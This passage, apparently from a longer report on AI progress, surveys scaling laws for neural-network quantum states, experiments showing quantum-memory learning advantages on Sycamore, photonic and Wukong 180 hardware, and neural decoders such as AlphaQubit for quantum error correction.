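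Forethought expects the opposite approach, letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, to work less well than its supporters hope. AI 2040, a proposal of this kind, would raise the largest training runs from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOPs by 2035. If an undiscovered method's advantage grew with compute $C$ as fast as the transformer's over the LSTM, in proportion to $C^{0.28}$, that millionfold increase would multiply the advantage by nearly 50. Even a clumsy trial would then reveal the method, so regulators would have to prevent discoveries that were becoming steadily easier to make.

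## Simulating quantum matter with neural networks: do the scaling laws carry over?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from language models, which learn from text written by people or other models. Physicists use similar networks to calculate the collective behaviour of many quantum particles, and these networks need no collected data. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, found that the error of these calculations also falls as a power law in compute, at a rate that depends strongly on the physical problem. Studies of molecules show a less regular pattern.

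### Wave functions and ground states

Some atoms act like tiny magnets because of a property called spin. In the simplest case, a measurement along a chosen direction finds each spin either up or down. Ten spins therefore have 1,024 possible configurations, and $N$ spins have $2^N$. A wave function assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every configuration. The squared size of the amplitude gives the probability of measuring that configuration. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel one another.

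A full description of $N$ spins needs $2^N$ amplitudes. For 40 spins that is about a trillion numbers, which would fill roughly 18 terabytes. For 400 spins it is about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists most often want to find the ground state, the state with the lowest possible energy, which a material approaches as it cools. From it they can work out, for instance, whether a system is stable or whether it is a superconductor. The energy follows from the Hamiltonian, a mathematical rule that describes how the particles interact.

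A neural-network quantum state replaces the list of amplitudes with a network that takes a configuration as input and outputs its amplitude. The network has far fewer parameters than there are configurations, so this works only if the amplitudes follow patterns that the network can express.

### A network that makes its own training data

No wave function has an average energy below that of the ground state. A lower energy is therefore always better, and the energy can serve as the loss. To estimate it, the training program draws configurations with the probabilities that the network itself assigns, and calculates a "local energy" for each configuration $\sigma$:

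$$E_{\text{loc}}(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma'} H_{\sigma\sigma'}\,\frac{\psi(\sigma')}{\psi(\sigma)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the amplitude, and $H_{\sigma\sigma'}$ is the entry of the Hamiltonian that links $\sigma$ to another configuration $\sigma'$. Most of these entries are zero. The program estimates the total energy by averaging the local energy over the samples. It then adjusts the parameters to lower this estimate, draws new samples from the changed network and repeats.

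For example, suppose two spins have an interaction that favours opposite directions, and the network gives "up, down" the amplitude $a$ and "down, up" the amplitude $b$. In suitable units, the local energies of these configurations are $-0.25 + 0.5\,b/a$ and $-0.25 + 0.5\,a/b$, respectively.

| Amplitudes $a$, $b$ | Local energies | Average energy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5 | −0.50 and −1.25 | −0.65 | 0.09 |
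| 1, −1 (ground state) | −0.75 and −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, the program draws "up, down" 80 per cent of the time, which gives the average of −0.65. Moving $b$ towards −1 lowers the energy until it reaches that of the ground state. The sign of $b$ matters as much as its size, because amplitudes of 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as the ground state but a much higher energy.

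More compute therefore also provides more data. Each run by Rende and colleagues drew 16,384 samples at each of 10,000 steps, or about 164 million. But a sample can take much more compute than a token of text. Knitter, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* that the network has to calculate an amplitude for every configuration linked to the sample. For the molecules they studied, this ranges from 190 extra forward passes for water to more than 4,500 for lithium chloride. Training a language model on a token takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

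### Measuring error without knowing the answer

For large systems, nobody knows the exact ground-state energy, so researchers can't measure the error directly. Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, proposed the V-score instead. For the spin models here it is

$$V = \frac{N\,\big(\langle H^2\rangle - \langle H\rangle^2\big)}{\langle H\rangle^2}$$

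where $\langle H\rangle$ is the average energy and the bracket in the numerator is its variance. In the ground state every local energy is the same, so the variance and the V-score are zero. The factor $N$ makes systems of different sizes comparable, because the variance typically grows in proportion to $N$ while the squared energy grows as $N^2$.

The first row of the two-spin table has a V-score of $2 \times 0.09/0.65^2$, or 0.43, and an energy 13 per cent away from the true value. When Wu and colleagues checked many methods against exactly solved models, the V-score reliably indicated the order of magnitude of the relative energy error.

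The V-score can still mislead, since every state with a definite energy has zero variance. The last row of the table has a perfect V-score but the wrong energy. Wu and colleagues choose the best method for each problem by its energy, then use that method's V-score to judge how hard the problem is.

Unlike a language model's loss, the V-score has a known floor of zero, so researchers can fit the exponent without first estimating the floor.

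### Four magnets and their exponents

Rende and colleagues trained transformers on grids of up to 20 by 20 spins, in which neighbouring spins favour opposite directions. On a square grid, all neighbours can point in opposite directions at once, alternating like the colours on a chessboard. On a triangular grid they can't, because if two corners of a triangle point in opposite directions, the third has to match one of them. Physicists call this frustration. A second interaction, between next-nearest neighbours, adds more frustration. On the square grid, for example, it favours opposite directions for diagonal neighbours, which point the same way in the chessboard pattern.

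The team fitted

$$V = A\,f^{-\alpha}N^{\beta}$$

where $f$ is the training compute in FLOPs, $N$ the number of spins and $A$ a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ does the same job as the scaling exponent $p$ for language models. Cutting the error to a tenth takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times the compute:

| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ | Compute for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 1.29 | 6 times |
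| Square grid with second interaction | 0.86 | 15 times |
| Triangular grid | 0.54 | 71 times |
| Triangular grid with second interaction | 0.40 | 316 times |

Even for the hardest physical model, error falls much faster with compute than it does for language models. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a language model would need about 400,000 times the compute to cut its reducible loss tenfold. The two kinds of error are too different to compare directly, but the calculation shows how much faster error can fall with compute when the target is a precise physical state. Error falls fastest for the unfrustrated square model, where physicists need the extra compute least because other methods can already solve it.

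The 316 figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data. In the main runs, the team varied only the number of layers, from two to eight, and kept the samples and steps fixed, so compute varied only about fourfold at each grid size. Under the fitted law, a fourfold increase in compute divides the V-score by about 6 for the easiest model but only by 1.7 for the hardest. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of a larger network from that of more samples, which the Chinchilla experiments did for text.

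The results also varied with the random seed. The team ran each configuration three times and reported the best run. This keeps failed runs from distorting the curve, but typical results would be worse. All the simulations took about 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, a quarter of the GPU-hours in the reinforcement learning study by Khatri and colleagues, which used newer chips.

### How different grids fall on one curve

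Plotted against compute, the V-scores for different grid sizes form separate lines, because a larger grid takes more compute to reach the same accuracy. Rewriting the formula as

$$V = A\left(f\,N^{-\beta/\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

shows how to bring them together. If the horizontal axis is $f N^{-\beta/\alpha}$ instead of $f$, the number of spins drops out and all the points should fall on one line. Rende and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make this happen, and for each model a single power law then fitted all the grid sizes well. Physicists call this a scaling collapse and use the same technique to study phase transitions, such as the point at which a magnet loses its magnetism.

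The two exponents are nearly equal. For the hardest model, $\alpha$ is 0.40 and $\beta$ is 0.42, a difference within the margin of error. The rescaled quantity is then $f/N$, the compute per spin. A 20 by 20 grid has 2.8 times as many spins as a 12 by 12 grid and needs about 2.8 times the compute for the same V-score. For these grids, the compute needed to run the network is also roughly proportional to $N$, so a network of a given design reaches about the same V-score on any of them. A physicist can therefore measure the curve on small grids and use it to estimate how much compute a large one needs.

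That estimate covers only part of the compute, because the team's $f$ counts one forward pass for each sample and leaves out the passes for the local energies. On a square grid of 400 spins, a sample can have up to 800 neighbouring pairs that each require another pass, and this number grows with the grid. The total compute needed to reach a given V-score should therefore grow closer to $N^2$ than to $N$. Including the missing passes would hardly change the exponent $\alpha$, because at a fixed grid size they multiply every compute total by about the same factor.

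### Built-in symmetry as an efficiency gain

For language models, most refinements of the transformer shift the loss curve without changing its slope. Rende and colleagues found the same for two variants of their network, which they tested on the 12 by 12 square grid with the second interaction. Their standard network divides the grid into patches of 4 by 4 spins. One variant used 2 by 2 patches, and the other combined these smaller patches with built-in translation symmetry, which means that shifting the whole pattern sideways changes nothing physical. Both variants reached lower V-scores than the standard network, and the same exponent fitted all three.

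Because the exponent is the same, the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale, but a given improvement in error is equivalent to a larger increase in compute on a harder problem. A design that halves the V-score gives a gain of $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 2.2 for an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.86 and 5.7 for 0.40.

The team calculates that the standard network would need about 40 layers to match the symmetric network's best result. That is five times the depth of the largest network in the main runs, but the saving in compute is less than fivefold because small patches alone make each layer take about four times as much compute. Symmetry helps mainly by reaching accuracies that extra layers can't, since training breaks down well before 40 layers.

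These tests compare variants of one design on one problem, so they don't rule out a difference in slope between kinds of network, like the one Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers.

### Where the law fails

Rende and colleagues trained some networks with up to 20 layers, but the V-score largely stopped falling beyond 12. Increasing the number of samples per step by 25 per cent, from 16,384 to 20,480, made little difference. Such a small increase is a weak test, but the team concludes that sampling is probably not the main cause of the plateau and suspects that the optimiser fails to find good solutions for very deep networks.

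Work on molecules supports this suspicion. *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called LAVA, which adds a second correction to each update. With LAVA, the energy error for benzene fell in proportion to $N_p^{-0.52}$, where $N_p$ is the number of parameters, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 84 times as many parameters. In tests of the older method on two molecules, larger networks helped much less for cyclobutadiene and followed no clear power law for ozone. For some systems, the team also had to train its largest networks for 400,000 or 500,000 steps instead of 300,000. Rende and colleagues trained their deepest networks for 10,000 steps, which may also have been too few.

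If a better optimiser can make the curve steeper, $\alpha$ depends partly on how the network was trained. This complicates Rende and colleagues' interpretation of $\alpha$ as a measure of how complex the ground state is, although $\alpha$ does fall as frustration rises on each kind of grid. The Kaplan exponents for language models changed for similar reasons when later researchers tuned the training more carefully.

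### Molecules and the Chinchilla rule

Chemists usually need a fixed accuracy for the whole molecule, whatever its size, conventionally 1 kilocalorie per mole. This is a harder target than a constant V-score, which allows the total error to grow with the system. Jiang and colleagues found that the computing time for a network of fixed size grew as about the 2.1th power of the number of electrons. Keeping to the fixed accuracy required larger networks, and the time then grew as about the 5.2th power. Doubling the number of electrons therefore multiplies the computing time by about 37, compared with about 4 for a network of fixed size. The time still grows more slowly than for CCSD(T), a standard high-accuracy method, where it grows as the seventh power.

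By the same reasoning, the spin results are less favourable. If the V-score is proportional to the relative error, keeping the total error fixed means lowering the V-score in proportion to $1/N$. Compute must then grow as $N^{1+1/\alpha}$, which is $N^{1.8}$ for the easiest spin model and $N^{3.5}$ for the hardest.

Knitter and colleagues tested whether the Chinchilla rule, which makes model size and training data grow together, also holds for molecules. They made 335 training runs on seven small molecules, from water to lithium oxide, with three kinds of network: a simple one called MADE, a recurrent one called RetNet, and a transformer. All three build a configuration step by step, much as a language model writes a sentence. The team then fitted a formula of the Chinchilla type,

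$$\text{error} = A_0 + \frac{A_1}{N_p^{\alpha_1}} + \frac{A_2}{D'^{\,\alpha_2}}$$

where $D'$ stands in for the amount of training data. It is the number of training steps multiplied by the share of all possible configurations that the network samples at each step. Minimising the error for a fixed budget gives $D' \propto N_p^{\alpha_1/\alpha_2}$, by the same derivation as for language models. For Chinchilla this power is close to 1.

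| Network | Power, from V-scores | Power, from energy errors |
|---|---|---|
| MADE | 0.52 | 2.94 |
| RetNet | 3.82 | 0.38 |
| Transformer | 3.35 | 8.28 |

None of these is close to 1, and the two measures of error lead to conflicting recommendations. If a RetNet's parameters double, $D'$ should increase 14-fold based on the V-scores but only 1.3-fold based on the energy errors. Rende and colleagues cite the study as reporting Chinchilla-type behaviour, which is true of the formula but not of the best split between parameters and $D'$.

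The study doesn't show that some other rule holds for molecules either, because the fits are poor. On a logarithmic scale they account for only 40 to 68 per cent of the variation in error. $D'$ also combines the amount of training with the size of the problem. Water has 441 possible configurations, so a network can sample all of them at every step. Lithium oxide has 41 million, and even the maximum of 16,000 samples covers only 0.04 per cent of them. The choice of molecule alone can therefore change $D'$ more than 2,000-fold, whereas the number of steps varied only fourfold. Knitter and colleagues consider the objection that $D'$ merely identifies the easier molecules. Their reply, that $D'$ tracks error more consistently than it tracks compute, answers it only in part.

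A cleaner design would vary size and training separately for each problem. *Scaling Neural Network Quantum States for Ab Initio Quantum Chemistry* (2026) comes closer to this, measuring eight model sizes at five stages of training. The advantage of larger models was clearer after enough training, and the benefit of further training depended on model size. The study therefore uses a formula in which size and training interact, as some recent work on language models does, and limits its advice on splitting a budget between them to the range it tested.

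Li, Poldmaa and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling universal Fermi network toward ground states*, checked whether larger networks approach the ground state. They took trained networks for systems of interacting electrons and tried to lower the energy further with diffusion Monte Carlo, an independent method. The improvement shrank steadily to zero as the networks grew.

### How much memory a quantum state requires

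Scaling curves don't explain why one state takes a larger network than another. Lu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws of Neural Quantum States*, derived a minimum for networks that generate a configuration one site at a time. Halfway through, everything the network can use about the first half must be in its memory. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the first half of a configuration reveals about the second. If the memory holds $\gamma$ numbers of $b$ bits each, an exact description requires

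$$\gamma \geq \frac{I}{b}$$

Lu and colleagues tested this on the toric code, a model from quantum error correction, for which $I$ grows in proportion to the width of the grid. A recurrent network, which like an LSTM has a memory of fixed size, needed wider layers as the grid grew from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10. A transformer did not, because it stores separate numbers for every site, so its memory grows with the grid. This is one reason why a transformer's advantage over a recurrent network can increase with the size of the problem.

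The order in which the network generates the sites can matter just as much. In one test on a system of strongly linked pairs, the required width grew slightly faster than the number of pairs when the network generated one member of every pair first and all the partners afterwards. The width hardly grew when the network generated partners one after the other. This better order requires no extra resources, and it reduces the required width more as the system grows.

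The formula is better at predicting how the required size grows than the size itself. For a 10 by 10 toric code, $I$ is 19 bits, so two 16-bit numbers would satisfy the minimum. The formula also covers only the probabilities, not the signs of the amplitudes, and leaves out the compute needed for training. It doesn't apply directly to the networks of Rende and colleagues, which don't generate configurations site by site. Nobody has yet derived the exponents for those networks from a property of the ground state.

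Some quantum states have almost no structure that a network can exploit. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) tested networks on the highly entangled states that certain quantum circuits produce, in which the particles can't be described separately. The networks needed almost as many parameters as there were configurations, and neither extra layers nor a different type of network helped. Moss, Orfi and colleagues (2025), in *Double descent*, trained networks on examples of known states. As the networks got larger, they first did better on new configurations, then worse, then better again. In modern deep learning, this second improvement helps to explain why very large networks work well, but here it began only when the network had many more parameters than the state had amplitudes.

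All these results come from calculations. Even the states that Lu and colleagues used to test learning from data had a known mathematical form. A low V-score means that a network has nearly solved the equations it was given, but not that those equations describe a real crystal. A physicist studying a system whose Hamiltonian is unknown can't calculate a local energy and has to get every sample from a measurement.

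## Learning from quantum experiments: when measurements are scarce, not compute

A quantum measurement yields much less than a page of text, because a language model can go through the same page ten times but a quantum state can be measured only once. McClean and Huang (2022) explain in *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* that measuring a state destroys its quantum character, so a particle that could seem to be in two places at once turns up at random in one of them. An unknown state also can't be copied beforehand, so the experimenter has to prepare it again for every further result, which takes more machine time.

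The experimenter must also choose what to measure. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, gives +1 or −1 when measured along any of three directions, called X, Y and Z. Measuring along X erases any information the qubit held about Y and Z.

The physicist Ehud Altman (2022) points out in *Learning from memories of quantum states* that the need to average over repeated measurements is usually not a serious problem. It becomes one when a property involves many qubits at once and the experimenter does not know in advance which property will matter.

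### A pattern hidden in twenty qubits

*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science* in 2022) builds a task of this kind from Pauli operators. Each operator is written as a list with one letter per qubit. X, Y or Z gives the direction in which to measure that qubit, and I means to ignore it. The operator's value is the product of the individual results. For $n$ qubits there are $4^n - 1$ such operators, not counting the one that ignores every qubit, which comes to about 1.1 trillion for 20 qubits.

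The team picked a secret operator $P$ and prepared copies of the state

$$\rho = \frac{I + \alpha P}{2^n}, \qquad \alpha = \pm 0.95.$$

Every other operator gives +1 and −1 equally often in this state, but $P$ gives the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time. The qubits are not entangled, so each has its own state in every copy. After all the measurements, the team names two operators, one of which is $P$, and the learner has to say which one is $P$.

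Suppose the learner measures each copy separately, in a random direction for each qubit. A typical $P$ has an X, Y or Z for 15 of the 20 qubits. A measurement gives information about $P$ only if all 15 directions match; otherwise the result is random. All 15 match on average once in $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, attempts.

A learner with a quantum memory can store one copy until the next is ready and measure the two together. X and Z are incompatible because the order of the two operations matters, with $XZ = -ZX$. But on two copies

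$$(X \otimes X)(Z \otimes Z) = XZ \otimes XZ = (-ZX) \otimes (-ZX) = (Z \otimes Z)(X \otimes X).$$

The two minus signs cancel, so a single joint measurement, called a Bell measurement, can give the values of $X \otimes X$, $Y \otimes Y$ and $Z \otimes Z$ at once. Repeating it for each of the $n$ pairs of qubits gives a value of $P \otimes P$ for every possible $P$. This value averages $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, for the secret operator and zero for any other. The measurement loses the sign of $\alpha$, so the task is only to identify which operator has the larger average in absolute value.

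Without noise, even one pair of copies helps a lot. The secret operator then gives +1 about 95 per cent of the time, and the other operator 50 per cent. A learner who picks the operator that gave +1, and guesses if both gave the same result, is right 73 per cent of the time.

### Why one copy at a time takes about $2^n$ experiments

Measuring single copies in random directions fails, but another one-copy strategy might succeed, such as choosing each measurement based on earlier results. To cover all one-copy strategies, Huang and colleagues represent each strategy as a tree, in which each node is an experiment, each branch a possible outcome, and each leaf a complete record of results. The learner can identify $P$ only if the probabilities of reaching the leaves depend on $P$.

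A single outcome can't depend much on most operators. Suppose the outcome corresponds to a quantum state $\phi$. If $\alpha$ is $\pm 0.9$, the value used in the proof, $P$ changes the outcome's probability by a factor of $1 \pm 0.9\langle\phi|P|\phi\rangle$. For any $\phi$, the squares of $\langle\phi|P|\phi\rangle$ over all $4^n$ operators add up to $2^n$. The operator that ignores every qubit accounts for 1 of this, so the average for the others is

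$$\frac{2^n - 1}{4^n - 1} = \frac{1}{2^n + 1}.$$

A measurement that is very sensitive to a few operators is therefore insensitive to nearly all the rest. This holds at every node, so choosing measurements adaptively does not get around it. Adding up the effect of $T$ experiments gives

$$T \geq \frac{2^n + 1}{0.8505} \ln\frac{2}{1 + 2\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of a wrong answer. For 20 qubits and 70 per cent accuracy, $T$ is at least about 275,000.

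With two copies at a time, the number of experiments needed to choose between two named operators does not grow with $n$ at all. Growth in proportion to $n$ appears in a harder task, finding $P$ among all the operators without a hint. Huang and colleagues use a standard inequality to limit the error for one operator. Applying it to all $4^n$ at once shows that the following number of pairs is enough:

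$$N = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\left(n \ln 4 + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in each average. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the secret operator averages 0.81, so we can still tell it apart from the others with an error of up to 0.405.

| Qubits | Copies needed one at a time to choose between two operators | Pairs sufficient to find $P$ among all operators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 270 | 190 |
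| 20 | at least 275,000 | 360 |
| 30 | at least 280 million | 530 |
| 40 | at least 290 billion | 700 |

The lower bound is on the number of experiments, and it holds even with unlimited computing afterwards. Extra compute can't replace samples here, because no data centre can recover information that 5,000 one-copy measurements don't contain. The bound therefore concerns sample efficiency, one of the three senses of faster learning distinguished at the start.

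Compute matters again once the data contain the answer. Checking all 1.1 trillion operators for 20 qubits against 360 pairs takes about $8 \times 10^{15}$ simple steps, which would take an H100 less than a minute at the speed used earlier. The same search for 40 qubits takes about $3 \times 10^{28}$ steps, more than the largest AI training runs use. A better search method would need fewer steps, but a quantum memory can turn a shortage of measurements into a shortage of compute.

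### The run on Google's processor

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on Sycamore, a Google processor with 53 superconducting qubits. They used up to 40 of them, half to hold the system under study and half to serve as memory. The processor prepared one copy of the state, moved it into memory, prepared a second copy and measured the two jointly.

The team then used a small neural network to interpret the results. They trained it on noiseless simulations with fewer than 8 qubits and applied it to real data from systems of 8 to 20 qubits. With at most 500 joint measurements, which used 1,000 copies, it reached 70 per cent accuracy on systems of up to 20 qubits. With one-copy measurements in random directions, accuracy was below 70 per cent for systems of 10 or more qubits, even with 5,000 copies.

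Measuring in random directions is not the best one-copy method, but the better one needs circuits too large for the chip, so the proven bound is a fairer comparison. Repeating the bound's calculation with the value of 0.95 used in the actual run lowers the minimum for 20 qubits from 275,000 copies to about 200,000, still 200 times as many as the joint method used.

Sycamore misread a qubit 3 to 7 per cent of the time, and about 20 of the 40 readings affect the answer for a typical operator. At a 5 per cent error rate, the signal shrinks to $0.9^{20}$, or about an eighth, of its noiseless size. This noise helps explain why a task that needs one or two pairs in theory might need many more in practice.

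In a second test, the processor ran unknown processes instead of preparing unknown states, using up to 1,388 gates (elementary operations). Half of the processes were symmetric under time reversal, and the rest were not. A program given no labelled examples separated the two groups cleanly using data from experiments with memory. It found no visible separation in data from conventional experiments that used each process the same number of times.

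In both tests, Google's team created the "unknown" system on the same chip they used to study it. To study a real material this way, an experimenter would have to transfer its quantum state into the memory without measuring it. Huang and colleagues said that sensors and converters good enough for this did not yet exist.

### Entangled light

*Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (Liu, Brunel and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to light in an experiment at the Technical University of Denmark. The team sent a series of light pulses through a process that randomly shifts each pulse's amplitude and phase. The shifts in different pulses are related, and the task is to learn their joint distribution, including its fine ripples. Measuring amplitude and phase together adds quantum noise, which blurs the ripples. The team cancelled part of this noise by entangling each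 pulse with a second one that bypassed the process, then measuring the two jointly.

The number of samples needed grows roughly as

$$N \sim \exp\left(2e^{-2r}|\beta|^2\right)$$

where $|\beta|$ measures how fine the ripples are and $r$ how strong the entanglement is. For these tasks, $|\beta|^2$ grows in proportion to the number of pulses. The team's entanglement reduced $e^{-2r}$ from 1 to about a third, so the number of samples still grew exponentially, but with an exponent a third as large. At large sizes even this leads to enormous savings.

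| Task | Pulses | Samples with entanglement | Samples without | Basis for the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a distribution | 100 | about $10^7$ | $7.3 \times 10^{18}$ | Extrapolation from smaller runs of one method |
| Detecting a feature of the distribution | 120 | $10^5$ | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | Proven minimum for any method without entanglement |

The headline of the university's announcement, Jensen (2025), *Proven quantum advantage*, uses the first row, contrasting 20 million years of measurement with 15 minutes. But the proof supports only the second row, a saving of 9.2 orders of magnitude. *Entangled light leads to quantum advantage*, Dumé (2025), reports that the physicists call their advantage "strong and unconditional", which also fits only the second row. In that row, the entangled method was right 56.3 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.5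 points. This is modestly better than guessing, which is right 50 per cent of the time, but any other method with the same number of samples would have done almost no better than guessing.

As on Sycamore, the team generated the signal itself, by mixing a weak laser beam into the pulses.

### How good the memory has to be

A memory that loses its contents is no better than none. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory*, worked out how much noise is too much in a related task, identifying a secret Pauli operator built into a process. Let $\lambda_X$, $\lambda_Y$ and $\lambda_Z$ be the shares of the three signals that survive storage in each memory qubit. The advantage can grow exponentially with the number of qubits only if

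$$\lambda_X^2 + \lambda_Y^2 + \lambda_Z^2 > 1.$$

If noise affects all three equally, at least 58 per cent of each must survive. The simple Bell measurement needs 63 per cent, but an error-correcting code can bring this close to 58. The proof covers only learners that store half of a fully entangled state. After numerical checks on small memories, Chen and colleagues conjecture that the limit applies to every strategy.

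They then ran nine pairs of qubits on Wukong 180, a superconducting processor, and added noise that weakened two of the three signals. When 88 per cent of each weakened signal survived, nine pairs gave a 21-fold advantage over learning without memory, and each further pair multiplied it by about 1.4. When 56 per cent survived, nine pairs did less than half as well as the method without memory. The turning point came at 63.6 per cent, the value the team had predicted from the processor's own noise. In another test, a three-qubit error-correcting code turned a shrinking advantage into a growing one, though this works only when the noise mostly affects two of the three signals.

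For tasks like these, access to quantum hardware takes the place of access to FLOPs. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them or waiting longer, but below the noise threshold, adding memory qubits of the same quality makes the experiment perform worse relative to an ordinary one.

Renting a processor does not guarantee quality either. Chen and colleagues used the calibration data supplied with Wukong 180 to choose twelve groups of four qubits, but seven of the groups contained a faulty or badly calibrated qubit. They had to test every candidate pair themselves. The platform's automatic correction of readings also exaggerated the joint signal by 39 per cent, so they used the raw counts.

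### One control qubit, and the question of usefulness

The large memories in these experiments may be unnecessary for some tasks. In *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit*, Kannan, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) connected one controllable qubit to a microwave cavity that served as a sensor. The signal shifts the field in the cavity by a random amount, and the task is to measure the strength of a ripple of frequency $k$ in the distribution of those shifts. With the qubit, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to $k$. A conventional sensor whose energy also grows in proportion to $k$ needs exponentially many measurements.

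At $k = 20$, the device could tell two signals apart with 70 per cent accuracy after about 100 measurements. A conventional sensor of equal energy would need at least ten million times as many. But it could match the result if its energy grew as a higher power of $k$, so an experimenter may be able to use a stronger probe instead of the qubit.

The team also proved that a single qubit of memory can give an exponential advantage, again at equal energy. When a signal changes over time and the sensor quickly loses its quantum state, one long-lived qubit can carry information from each moment to the next. The number of measurements needed to find how $m$ moments are related then does not grow with $m$. Without such a qubit, the sensor needs a number that grows exponentially with $m$, no matter how much processing follows.

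Kannan and colleagues criticise earlier research for mostly establishing worst-case separations or existence theorems instead of practical advantages. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation, calling the learning problem in its experiment "contrived". The problem was selected because a proof of quantum advantage already existed for it. That choice makes sense for a first demonstration, but it means the size of the advantage doesn't indicate how often a working physicist would encounter one.

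The practical cases of Kannan and colleagues come from simulations, and the gains are smaller than exponential. In a simulated search for streams of axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter, the improvement was quadratic, so a task that takes a million measurements with the best existing methods would take about a thousand. For decoding weak radio signals, the simulated receiver needed about 100 times fewer measurements than an entangled receiver without the control qubit. Either gain would be valuable if real instruments could achieve it.

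### When ordinary measurements are enough

Many properties that physicists care about involve only a few neighbouring particles, and these take far fewer measurements to estimate. If an experimenter measures every qubit in a random direction, the directions of any two qubits match a given two-qubit operator in one of nine measurements on average, whether the system has 20 qubits or 2,000. A single set of 9,000 measurements therefore gives about 1,000 useful results for every such operator on every pair of neighbours, without quantum memory.

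*Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (2021) builds on this by proving that an ordinary machine-learning program can learn from measurements of some ground states to predict properties of others. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples and the computing time grow only as a power of the system's size.

The guarantee has several conditions. The particles must interact locally and sit in a space of limited dimension, such as a chain or a grid. Every system in the family must have an energy gap, a clear difference between the ground state's energy and the next one up. The new system must belong to the same phase of matter as the examples, and the property being predicted must be a sum of local ones. Even then, the prediction is accurate on average over the family, not necessarily in every case, and demanding more accuracy can steeply raise the number of examples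 needed.

Under these conditions, a small change in the material causes only a small change in its local properties, so the program can use measurements of one system to learn about similar ones. The Sycamore task lacks this regularity. Changing one letter of the secret operator produces a state in which the old operator averages zero, and the pattern typically extends over three quarters of the qubits. The two theorems don't conflict, because the lower bound applies to someone who knows nothing about where a pattern might be, and physicists usually know a good deal about that.

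### Decoding errors, where compute can make the data

Quantum processors also produce a kind of data that ordinary computers can simulate. Qubits are so error-prone that long calculations will need error correction, which spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, the most studied scheme for superconducting chips, extra qubits repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits are consistent, without revealing the stored information. A program called a decoder then has to use the failed checks to work out whether the logical qubit has flipped. The code's size is measured by its distance $d$, the smallest number of physical errors that can go unnoticed. A surface code of distance $d$ uses $2d^2 - 1$ physical qubits.

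Decoding suits neural networks because a simulator can generate as many examples, each with the correct answer, as the developer has compute for. Ordinary computers can easily simulate the circuits used for these checks, even though they can't simulate quantum computers in general. The tests in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) used up to 25 billion simulated experiments of 120 cycles each. At one microsecond per cycle, a real chip would have to run continuously for 35 days to produce that many, and nobody had built a chip large enough for the paper's biggest codes.

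Simulated errors don't exactly match real ones. *Learning Neural Decoding with Parallelism and Self-Coordination for Quantum Error Correction* (2025) lists some of the differences. On real hardware, error rates vary from qubit to qubit, neighbouring operations disturb one another (crosstalk), and qubits sometimes leave the two states they are supposed to use (leakage).

Senior and colleagues therefore trained Google's AlphaQubit 2 decoder in three stages for use on the company's 105-qubit Willow chip. The first stage used simulations with generic noise. The second used simulations based on an error model fitted to measurements of the chip, and the third used a sample of the chip's own data. Training on simulations also began with small codes and short experiments before moving on to larger codes and longer experiments.

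### How much compute can improve a decoder

The first AlphaQubit, published in 2024, was accurate but slow. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that it achieved an error-suppression factor of 2.18 on a Google surface code, compared with 2.04 for a strong conventional decoder. This is the factor by which the logical error rate falls each time the code distance rises by two. The difference of 0.14 is not much larger than the 0.09 margin of error on AlphaQubit's figure, but if both factors held over six such steps, the difference would compound, and AlphaQubit would make a third fewer logical errors than the conventional decoder.

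AlphaQubit, though, took about 24 microseconds per cycle, while a superconducting chip produces new checks about every microsecond. If a decoder falls behind, its backlog grows exponentially.

| Decoder | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit 2, full version | Simulated surface code, distance 23 | $7.3 \times 10^{-11}$ logical errors per cycle |
| AlphaQubit 2, full version | Simulated surface code, distance 11 | $1.89 \times 10^{-6}$ |
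| AlphaQubit 2, fast version | Simulated surface code, distance 11 | $3.73 \times 10^{-6}$, at under 1 microsecond per cycle |

At distance 11 the full version was 9.6 times as fast as the original AlphaQubit. The fast version, a smaller network, took about a sixth of the full version's processing time per cycle, but the full version had roughly half the error rate. By comparison, going from distance 11 to distance 23 with the full version reduces errors about 26,000-fold, but it takes 1,057 physical qubits instead of 241. These simulations also use a physical error rate of 0.15 per cent, which would require better hardware than Willow.

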